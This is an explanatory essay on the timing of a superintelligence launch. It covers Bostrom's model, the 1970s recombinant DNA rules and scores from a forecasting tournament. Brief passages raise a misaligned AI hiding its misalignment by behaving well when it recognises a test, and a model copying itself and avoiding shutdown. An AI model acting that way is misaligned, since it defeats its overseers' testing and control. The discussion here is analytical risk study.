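Except for the row with $s$ at 0.2, the waits in the table match Bostrom's own. (One entry in his larger table is wrong: for a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the wait should be about 31 years, not 14.3. A reader found the error by running the model again.)

The threshold, the level of risk below which the model recommends launching at once, depends heavily on how fast safety research reduces the risk, which people may know even less about than the risk itself. If a government thinks the risk is 20 percent and that safety work halves it every year, it should wait 2.6 years. If a careful review then finds that safety research cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year, the threshold rises from 3.4 to 69 percent, and the government should launch at once. So in this model bad news about safety research can speed up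 a launch. This happens because the model counts only people now alive, most of whom would die before such slow research made much difference.

### How much the other assumptions matter

Once waiting is an option, the exact figure of 1,400 years has little effect on the threshold, provided the gain in lifespan is large, although the figure looks like the weakest part of the model and some readers thought it arbitrary. With $s$ at 0.2, the threshold is 10.8 percent for 1,400 years and would be 11.1 percent if a successful launch made people immortal. But if remaining life rose only to 60 years, the threshold would be 3.7 percent.

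Bostrom also tries discounting, which means people care less about a year of life the further off it is. A discount rate of 3 percent a year lowers the launch-or-never threshold from 97 to 44 percent, since most of the 1,400 years lie in the distant future. With $s$ at 0.2, the same rate lowers the waiting threshold only from 10.8 to 9.5 percent.

Bostrom grants that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He therefore adds risk aversion, based on studies of how people value length of life. With this risk aversion, the 3 percent discount rate and a life after launch that is twice as good, the best plan is to wait 8.4 years if the risk of killing everyone starts at 50 percent and safety work cuts it by 10 percent a year. The risk at launch would then be 20.6 percent.

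The best launch date also differs from person to person. With $s$ at 0.2, the threshold is 33 percent for someone who can expect ten more years without superintelligence, and 7 percent for someone who can expect sixty. If the risk were 20 percent, the first person would want to launch immediately and the second would want to wait about five years. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or ill have less to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst off would generally make the best date earlier.

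### Hurrying first and pausing later

Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system that is ready to launch, because researchers can then study that system and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios, the system already exists, and safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. If the risk starts at 20 or 50 percent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the rate drops to 5 percent.

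Bostrom then lets the decision-maker bring forward the date when the system is built. Suppose it would normally be five years away, the risk today is 20 percent, and safety work before the system exists cuts the risk by only 5 percent a year. The best plan is to build the system immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch would come 3.7 years before the system would normally have been built.

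An AI advisor that accepted this model would recommend developing faster now and pausing before launch. Finding that the risk is high doesn't by itself make hurrying a mistake, because hurrying gets researchers sooner to the stage where they learn most. But a developer that hurried and then didn't pause would launch with the risk hardly reduced.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, push development into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. He thinks the least troublesome kind of pause is one where the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, since that ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he notes that the leaders are only a few months apart, which would leave little room for a pause of 1.3 years.

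### Adding safety tests

Bostrom's testing model drops the earlier assumption that the decision-maker knows the risk. When the system first exists, its chance of killing everyone is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. The decision-maker considers all seven equally likely, so her average estimate is 50 percent.

Safety work then reduces the risk at the uneven rates described above. She runs a new test each time the risk has fallen by 20 percent since the last one. The probability that the system fails a test equals its risk at that moment. After each result, she updates her probabilities for the seven starting levels of risk and either launches or keeps waiting.

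By the first test, the seven possible risks have fallen to four-fifths of their original size, so the average is 40 percent. That is also the chance that the system fails. If it passes, her estimate drops to about 24 percent, because passing is more common among safer systems. If it fails, her estimate rises to about 64 percent. (The two average out to 40 percent, as the last section's rule requires.)

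A system with a 20 percent risk passes a test four times in five, and one with a 10 percent risk passes nine times in ten, so passing a few tests is weak evidence of which risk a system has. The tests are also rare. With the rates in the first scenario, she runs the first after about two months, the second after about seven and the third after about twenty. After that, the tests are more than four years apart.

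Bostrom compares the best policy using these tests with the best fixed pause without them. In the scenario where the system already exists, the fixed pause is 3.9 years whatever the true risk. With tests, the average wait is 1.4 years if the starting risk is 1 percent, 4.9 years if it is 50 percent and 8.9 years if it is 99 percent. Testing leads to an earlier launch when the system keeps passing and a later one when it keeps failing.

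Bostrom models eight scenarios, which vary the time until the system exists and the pace of safety research. Tests lengthen the average wait in four of them and shorten it in the other four.

| Scenario | Average wait without tests | With tests | Risk at launch without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System exists now; the third stage of safety work cuts risk by 5 percent a year | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9 percent | 20.6 percent |
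| System exists now; the third stage cuts risk by 10 percent a year | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4 percent | 16.9 percent |
| System exists in 5 years; 10 percent a year before then and in the third stage | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1 percent | 11.5 percent |
| System exists in 20 years; 5 percent a year before then and in the third stage | 1.3 years | 0.9 years | 9.4 percent | 9.6 percent |

In the second scenario, a cautious decision-maker without tests would wait 6.3 years, because the system might be very dangerous and safety work is still making it safer. With tests, she can launch once the system looks safe. She launches two years earlier on average and accepts a slightly higher chance of killing everyone. By her own values she is still better off, as the waiting decision-maker in the last section was.

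Tests raise expected utility by 0.06 to 3.6 percent in the eight scenarios. Bostrom attributes the small gain partly to how rare and insensitive he made the tests, and says real tests might also show researchers where to direct their work.

He also calls it crucial that decision-makers be "willing and able" to let the test results change what they do. Otherwise the tests are worth no more to them than the test in the last section was to the pessimist or the optimist.

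The model also assumes that dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for forgetting that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its misalignment. Likewise, in Bostrom's model, if the most dangerous systems could recognise a test and behave well in it, they would pass as often as the safe ones, and someone following the best policy would launch them early too.

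### Whose interests count

Häggström mainly criticizes Bostrom's paper, which shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. He objects that it counts only people alive today, although much of Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future. He also thinks it ignores most of what living people want. He says most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would not answer 95 percent, 20 percent, or even 1 percent.

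His guess seems right, but what it shows is less clear. In the launch-or-never model, someone who would accept a risk of at most 1 percent must value living 1,400 more years only about 1 percent more than living 40. Some people may feel that way. Others may care about things the model leaves out, such as their grandchildren or the survival of humanity, or may not believe they would get the 1,400 years.

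Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, where readers made similar objections. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit commented that the paper combines a person-affecting view with an impoverished idea of welfare, which leaves out people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. He also thinks the surgery comparison implicitly replaces the patient with a social planner as the one who decides.

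Bostrom replies that the patient still makes the decision and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform that decision. On children, he points to the paper's argument that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since old people want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and young people want an earlier one for their parents' sake. This argument covers only relatives who are already alive. He concedes that the wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he left for future work.

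Another commenter, Oliver Habryka, says the choice of ethical view determines the answer before any modelling starts. He argues that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. The launch-or-never model does set a minimum chance, since a generation expecting 40 more years should gamble only if its chance of getting 1,400 is better than about 3 percent. But a 4 percent chance would have been enough, and few people like to think their ancestors might have taken that gamble.

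Bostrom answers that governments care even less about distant generations than his critics suppose. They spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on comforts for people now living, and they leave debts to those who come later. Habryka replies that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. His argument seems better, because the model depends on people placing no value on humanity continuing after them, and a tendency to favour the present doesn't show that. However, one commenter cites a survey in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not rate extinction as uniquely bad, so public opinion may be closer to the model than Habryka thinks.

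Even a small concern for future generations can delay the launch by years. The reader who found the error in Bostrom's table also worked out what would happen if people now alive gave up 10 percent of their life expectancy for later generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent that safety work cuts by 10 percent a year, the launch would move from 8 months away to 11 years away. Life expectancy for people now alive would fall from 1,120 more years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 percent to about 6 percent.

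Readers also questioned whether superintelligence is the only way to live much longer. One complained that the paper covers progress in biotechnology only as a variation on the main model, without estimating how likely it is. Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would lengthen the best wait. In the paper's model, if death rates fall sharply once the system exists, the best pause in the first scenario rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years for a starting risk of 50 percent. But Bostrom doubts such medicine will arrive soon without advanced AI, and adds that a nuclear war or pandemic could kill people while they wait.

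Another reader objected that a launch could lead to something worse than death, for instance if a few powerful people used an obedient AI to rule everyone else forever. The model doesn't include such an outcome. If, for illustration, half of failed launches gave everyone 1,400 years of life as bad as life now is good, the launch-or-never threshold would fall from 97 to 65 percent.

### The paper's effect on policy

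The thought of policymakers reading the paper also gives Häggström nightmares, and he fears the paper will encourage Amodei in particular to press ahead. He also faults Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström calls the restriction to living people a deniability clause, because Bostrom can always say that he was only working out what one view implies. Kulveit expects people to quote the paper as vague support for going faster and to fall back on the technical result when someone challenges them.

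In his replies on LessWrong, Bostrom says that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or that he endorses it all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. He accepts that people may well quote the paper the way Kulveit describes, and says he has no particular talent for staying on message.

Bostrom's defence of the method is reasonable, since philosophers often follow a single assumption to see where it leads. But the paper doesn't always make clear that its argument depends on that assumption. As Habryka points out, its conclusion states without qualification that surgery is the appropriate comparison for building superintelligence, and a hurried official could easily take that as a finding about what to do.

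### Counting future generations

Bostrom himself has made the best-known argument for the other side. As he recalls in a footnote to the new paper, his "Astronomical Waste" (2003) showed that very long delays in developing technology can in theory be best if they lower existential risk and one counts everyone who might ever live.

The threshold formula shows why. For people now alive, the main price of waiting is that 2.5 percent of them die each year. For humanity as a whole, those deaths don't end the future, because new people are born. What waiting risks is that some other disaster destroys humanity first. If the chance of that is $h$ a year, and the small loss from starting a very long future slightly later is ignored, the threshold becomes

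$$P^* = \frac{h}{s + h}$$

If $h$ is 0.1 percent (a made-up figure) and $s$ is still 0.2, the threshold falls from 11 percent to about 0.5 percent. A 5 percent risk then justifies waiting about 11.5 years, although people now alive should launch immediately at that risk. A 50 percent risk justifies waiting 23 years instead of 7.7.

The effect of bad news about safety research also changes. If the risk were 20 percent and a government learned that research was cutting it by only 1 percent a year, the government's threshold would be 9 percent, and it should wait nearly 80 years for the risk to fall that far.

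Two advisors who agreed about the risk and the progress of safety research could therefore give opposite advice. If both put the risk at 5 percent, one who counted only living people would favor launching, while one who also counted future people would favor waiting more than a decade. Better forecasting could not settle this dispute, since it is about whose lives matter.

Counting future generations doesn't always push the threshold close to zero. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the risk of launching against the other risks humanity faces while it waits, and was surprised at how easily a launch risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. With $h$ at 0.5 percent and safety work cutting the launch risk by 10 percent a year, the formula gives a threshold of about 4.5 percent. The worse a forecaster thinks the other risks are, the sooner they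 should want to launch.

Binder also found that selfish actors, who care about their own survival, should accept bigger gambles than humanity should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. In Bostrom's model with $s$ at 0.2, someone facing a 50 percent risk waits 7.7 years and launches when it has fallen to 10.8 percent. If a new technique immediately cut the risk to 10 percent, they would launch right away, nearly eight years earlier, with almost the same chance of extinction.

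## Recombinant DNA research, where risk studies loosened the rules

Nobody can check Bostrom's thresholds against an outcome, because nobody has launched a superintelligence, but the outcome of recombinant DNA research is known. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, usually so that a bacterium will copy the result. In 1974 American biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to go ahead with most of the work under safeguards. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, issued strict guidelines. Five years later it exempted most of the research from them.

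### What scientists feared

In 1971 Berg's laboratory was planning to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who became director of NIH in 1975. Biologists often copied DNA in *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and Pollack worried that genes from a tumour virus might reach people that way. Other researchers feared that they might make viruses more virulent or bacteria resistant to antibiotics, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. None of these researchers had evidence that any of this would happen, and Johnson's 1982 briefing for the US Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*,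 describes the original concern as a conjecture.

The 1976 guidelines banned some experiments and sorted the rest by how dangerous they might be. Bernard Talbot, an NIH official, describes the system in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. It had four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. It also had three levels of biological containment, which relied on bacteria that survive poorly outside a laboratory. For the stricter levels, researchers weakened the bacteria further, for example by making them sensitive to sunlight and bile.

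An accident could start an epidemic only if several things went wrong in turn. The bacteria had to escape the lab, and then either live in somebody's gut or pass their new DNA to bacteria that could. The DNA had to make its host harmful, and the harmful bacteria had to spread from person to person. Scientists could study each step without causing an epidemic. Because the guidelines restricted the most feared experiments by default, reassuring results could speed research up.

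### The Falmouth workshop

Most researchers used a laboratory strain of the bacterium called *E. coli* K-12, which came from a hospital patient in the 1920s. In June 1977 experts met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to pool old and new information about it. According to Talbot, they concluded that K-12 is harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA cannot turn it into an organism that causes disease. After half a century in laboratories, the strain could no longer settle in a normal human or animal gut. Researchers also usually inserted a gene or less into a cell that already had thousands.

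Much of this was old knowledge that had not reached the people who wrote the rules. Fredrickson writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the molecular biologists who drafted them lacked advice from experts on infections, who better understood how unlikely an epidemic strain was. People who want AI advisors often hope they will bring what one field knows to decision-makers in another, as happened at Falmouth, where that knowledge supported looser rules.

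Supporters of looser rules could also point out that by around the end of 1977, scientists in the United States and abroad had carried out more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA, with no sign of harm. That record was weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if each study had a 1 percent chance of causing visible harm, there would be about a one in twelve chance that 250 studies would cause none. So confidence in 1977 that the research was safe had to be based mainly on what was known about K-12.

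The workshop's main question, whether K-12 could cause an epidemic, was also narrower than the public's worry. A strain that can't cause an epidemic might still make a laboratory worker ill, or pass its new DNA to hardier bacteria in the worker's gut. A finding about K-12 was little evidence about the risks of experiments in other organisms. NIH held further meetings on viruses and plant pathogens before it revised the guidelines.

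### The polyoma experiments

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH designed a more direct test. They planned to put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice and can cause tumours in hamsters, into K-12 and see whether the bacteria could infect animals. Mice catch polyoma easily, so the test had a good chance of detecting any danger.

In 1977 Time's *Doomsday* described preparations for "worst case" experiments with animal tumour viruses. NIH had nearly finished a P4 laboratory in a sealed trailer behind barbed wire. That May, opponents went to court to stop the Rowe and Martin study. They lost in March 1978, when the court found that NIH had taken a "hard look" at the consequences of recombinant DNA experiments. The opponents had a point, since the researchers had to build the thing people feared in order to test it. But without the study, people would have had to rely more on expert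 opinion.

The team first needed to know how infectious polyoma DNA was by itself. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus particles at infecting mice, but that a dose of between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a microgram was still enough, on average, to infect a mouse. Mice that ate microgram amounts, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected. Injection was therefore a very sensitive test, so a failure to infect mice that way would be informative.

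In the main experiments, also reported in 1979, the team fed mice live K-12 bacteria carrying polyoma DNA on plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. They injected other mice with the same kind of bacteria, and neither group became infected. However, mice did become infected when the researchers injected them with a bacterial virus carrying two polyoma genomes joined end to end, though much less readily than with polyoma itself.

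*Interrupting the early region of polyoma virus DNA enhances tumorigenicity* (1979) reports that cutting the viral DNA within one gene made it markedly more likely than intact DNA to cause tumours in newborn hamsters. Researchers make recombinant DNA with the same kind of cutting enzymes, so the process could in principle make the DNA more dangerous. However, this test injected purified DNA into newborn animals, which is very different from a worker swallowing a few bacteria.

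Other small trials were also reassuring. In *Cloning of cauliflower mosaic virus (CLMV) DNA in Escherichia coli*, Szeto, Hamer and colleagues (1977) copied a plant virus's DNA in *E. coli* and found that the resulting plasmid did not infect test plants.

### How NIH loosened the rules

Within six months of the guidelines' release, Fredrickson thought they clearly needed revising, but they barely changed for two and a half years. They included no procedure for revision. NIH had to publish drafts, hold hearings, answer critics and satisfy its parent department. It sent the 1978 proposal to more than 2,500 people and received 170 responses. The first revision took effect in January 1979, about eighteen months after Falmouth.

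| Revision | What changed | Evidence or reason given |
|---|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments; exemption for those judged least hazardous; a procedure for later changes | Falmouth consensus, later expert meetings and public comments |
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for some K-12 experiments; for many, notice to a local committee instead of NIH | Experience and, in part, NIH risk experiments |
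| November 1980 | Lower containment for further host cells; simpler notification | The same |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts | A letter from representatives of local biosafety committees |
| April 1982 | Rules still mandatory for institutions with NIH money; prior review for certain experiments | Advisory committee vote, 17 to 3 |

According to Johnson, about 80 percent of studies used K-12, so the July 1981 change alone removed roughly that share of recombinant DNA research from the guidelines. The letter that prompted the change came from people who supervised the work locally and reported no new experiment.

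NIH published the first revision before the polyoma papers appeared, so that revision relied mainly on expert judgement about K-12. The experiments mattered more later. Talbot says the scientific support for the changes came partly from risk experiments NIH funded under a programme it first proposed in April 1979.

The restrictions had also made it harder to find out whether the work was safe. In the preface to his memoir, Fredrickson writes that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks" by severely limiting experiments.

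NIH did not loosen the rules as far as some scientists wanted. In April 1981 David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, and Allan Campbell, who had attended it, proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee asked a working group to review the guidelines, and the group opposed making them voluntary. The committee wavered, then voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory.

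### What happened afterwards

LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the committee, estimates in the foreword to the memoir that Asilomar and the committee set research back by two or three years at most. By 1983, according to Talbot, scientists in thousands of laboratories had over ten years made millions of recombinant DNA clones (bacteria or other cells carrying copies of the inserted DNA), and nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. Bacteria were making insulin, growth hormone and interferon. The National Library of Medicine says that three decades of research produced no new epidemic pathogen by accident.

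The technique spread well beyond medicine. In 1984, state agricultural stations and veterinary colleges ran 495 biotechnology projects with federal farm money, and 267 of them used recombinant DNA, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Congress considered many bills to regulate the research, but none reached the floor of either house. Private companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

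Drug companies' research spending rose from $1.5 billion in 1980 to $22.4 billion in 2000, according to figures from their trade association that Walters quotes. Looser DNA rules can explain only some of that increase. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent living organisms made in the laboratory, and Congress made it easier for universities to patent inventions made with public money.

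### Why the rules loosened

Many participants believe that scientists were right to relax their caution as they learned more. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* likewise says that within a few years scientists' experience showed the dangers to be minimal. Walters thinks both the early caution, given what anyone knew in 1975, and its later relaxation were reasonable.

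Historians such as Susan Wright and Sheldon Krimsky argue that professional and commercial interests influenced which risks scientists studied and how they interpreted the results. In *Molecular Politics*, Wright compares American and British policy and explains both as the product of struggles among companies, scientists, universities, trade unions and public interest groups. The book's chapter that covers Falmouth is called "Defusing the Controversy", and one of its headings puts "new evidence" in quotation marks.

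The scientists had a personal stake in the research. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) counted about $1.44 million in NIH grants to Stanford's biochemists alone for recombinant DNA projects, and claimed that junior faculty at Harvard risked their careers by objecting to senior colleagues' research. It quoted Rowe, of the polyoma experiments, on what the work meant to young molecular geneticists: "You're dead if you don't do it." The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the agency paying for most of the research should not also regulate it. When Congress took up bills with heavy penalties, scientists and their organisations lobbied hard against them, and many cited the new, lower estimates of risk.

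The absence of disasters since then suggests that the scientists were right about K-12, but it can't settle the dispute, because people can reach a correct conclusion for self-interested reasons. Fredrickson warns against judging Asilomar in hindsight, since the people there didn't know that the hazards would never appear. The same warning applies to judging those who relaxed the rules.

Other kinds of evidence would help more, such as whether people with less to gain reached the same view. Here the participants' account holds up quite well. Experts on infectious disease, who mostly didn't depend on gene splicing for their careers, were the most confident that K-12 was safe. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council stopped some research at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied the risks. The board included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business,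 and none of its members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The recommendation came in January 1977, before Falmouth, so it supports allowing the research more than loosening the rules.

Another question is whether countries that gave other groups a say reached different answers from the same facts. Britain's advisory committee included trade union representatives of laboratory workers, and British policy differed from American policy from 1976 to 1978. Later both countries relaxed their rules at about the same time. This could be because both had learned the same facts or because each feared losing an industry to the other. To tell which, a historian would need to know whether the British committee changed its mind when new results arrived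 or when companies threatened to leave.

Another test is how officials treated unwelcome results and unanswered questions. If interests decided the matter, we would expect officials to have ignored findings such as the increased tumours in hamsters, or to have avoided paying for experiments likely to alarm people. The polyoma study is some evidence against this, because its designers picked a virus that would readily show a problem. But Falmouth's focus on epidemics made it easy to treat an answer about K-12 as an answer about the whole technology, which is the sort of bias the historians describe. The minutes and funding records would show whether the critics' other questions got the same attention.

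The central finding about K-12 was probably sound, since independent experts supported it and later experience was consistent with it. But people's interests probably affected how quickly the findings led to looser rules and which remaining doubts they felt able to drop. Scientists wanted to resume their work, which gave them a strong reason to publicise good news, but they would have found it much harder to act on that wish if K-12 had infected the mice.

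### What made the risk testable

Researchers could test for danger without causing a disaster. They could put a tumour virus's genes into a weakened bacterium inside a sealed laboratory, and if a mouse fell ill, they learned about the risk with no harm beyond the mouse. They could then repeat the test with a different dose or another way of carrying the DNA, as the polyoma team did.

AI researchers can do some of this. They can run a model on an isolated computer, repeat a test thousands of times and study small failures such as deception in a made-up task. Developers run many such tests on their own models, which raises Chargaff's objection again.

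But biologists had advantages that AI researchers lack. K-12 remained much the same organism from one experiment to the next, so a result from 1977 still applied in 1981. AI developers keep building more capable systems, which may do things that their tested predecessors couldn't. Biologists could also weaken the bacteria and still learn most of what they wanted from the inserted genes, whereas a weakened AI system may lack the very abilities that would make the full version dangerous. Häggström also worries that a misaligned AI might hide the danger during a test, which bacteria cannot do.

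Biologists also built up a long record of separate trials. If each clone had a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm that someone would notice, there would be about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case after three million clones. AI researchers can't build a similar record for catastrophes, because there would be no more trials after the first one. They can count only lesser failures and the separate steps that might lead to a catastrophe. How much they can learn from those depends on how well they understand the steps, and they have nothing like the decades of work on infection that the experts at Falmouth could draw on.

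## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its later scoring

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so any estimate of the probability of one relies on judgement. Superforecasters are an obvious group to ask, because they have a record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within a few years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought them together with specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers to see whether people with opposing views could persuade one another. The superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe much less likely than the AI specialists did, and after four months of discussion hardly anyone had changed their view.

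### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. A 2025 announcement by the Forecasting Research Institute lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but probably swapped the two numbers, since 88 superforecasters answered the main AI questions.

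Over four stages, participants discussed the questions in teams and revised their forecasts and written reasons. They could win money for accurate forecasts and for reasons that improved other people's forecasts. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. These definitions are narrower than the one used in most of this reference because they exclude a takeover by AI systems that left most people alive.

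| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 (median) | Extinction from AI by 2100 (median) |
|---|---|---|
| All 88 superforecasters | 2.13 percent | 0.38 percent |
| The 16 superforecasters who best predicted others' forecasts | 1.82 percent | 0.088 percent |
| All AI experts (about 30) | 12 percent | 3 percent |
| The 5 AI experts who best predicted others' forecasts | 3 percent | 0.24 percent |

The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward people, and it would have learned little by waiting, as Scott Alexander pointed out in 2023 on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The experts put the risk at 3 percent and the superforecasters at 0.4 percent, so humanity's survival is 97 percent likely on the first estimate and 99.6 percent likely on the second. If humanity survived, someone who began by thinking the two groups equally credible would end up only 50.7 percent confident in the superforecasters.

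For questions about years after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast. They scored higher the closer their predictions were to the others' actual forecasts. The hope is that people who reason well about a question can also predict what other good reasoners will conclude. Hadshar reports some evidence that people who do well at this also make better short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether they make better long-range ones.

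Within both groups, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk, as the table shows, though there were only five experts in the best-scoring group. If the scores track accuracy, this is a reason to believe the lower numbers. But the superforecasters scored higher than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may simply know one another's opinions.

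A person with an unusual opinion who assumes that others share it will also score badly, whether or not the opinion is true. This seems to have happened in the tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI expected other people's long-range estimates to be higher than they were.

### Why so few people changed their minds

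Karger and colleagues write that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were ideal reasoners weighing faint clues about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when they are unlikely to face an embarrassing correction. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones.

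Participants offered more ordinary explanations. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that the organisers spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions and that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He thought many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Others, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, said that the written exchanges were slow and the notes hasty. One reader pointed out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

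The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller, later study of 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand one another's arguments, but converged very little. So poor discussion can't be the whole explanation for their disagreement.

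The institute also asked how events that might happen by 2030 would change each side's estimate. The most useful of these would close only about one point of an initial gap of roughly 25 points. In one, an independent body such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said this would raise their estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent, but they gave it only about a 1 percent chance of happening. By the averaging rule set out earlier, their estimate could therefore fall only to about 0.09 percent if it did not happen.

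Karger was surprised by how much the two sides agreed about the longer term. Each gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would exceed human performance in at least 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. Over the next 1,000 years, the worried group gave a 40 percent chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing, and the sceptics gave 30 percent. Much of their disagreement is about when the danger will come. Such a sceptic could oppose slowing AI now and still expect slowing it to become necessary later.

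### Scoring the near-term questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

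Both groups expected much slower AI progress than occurred. Three of the four AI questions were about the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about when AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
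|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Olympiad gold standard in 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |
| Average | 9.7 percent | 24.6 percent |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the same rapid improvement in language models produced all four, so the evidence is probably closer in strength to one outcome than to four.

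The experts' forecasts were further off than the superforecasters' on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines removed about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. The climate experts and the AI experts were different people, but specialists may tend to expect a lot from the technology they study, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

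Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, and there is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule.

### Proceeding because the best forecasters see little risk

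Superforecasters put the risk of extinction below half a percent, and someone could argue that companies should go ahead because superforecasters have the best records. That argument assumes that a good record on near-term questions carries over to forecasts of a rare event decades away.

The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero. Thirty-eight questions measure a person's skill only roughly, so the test could have missed a weak link, but the result gives no reason to prefer either low or high estimates.

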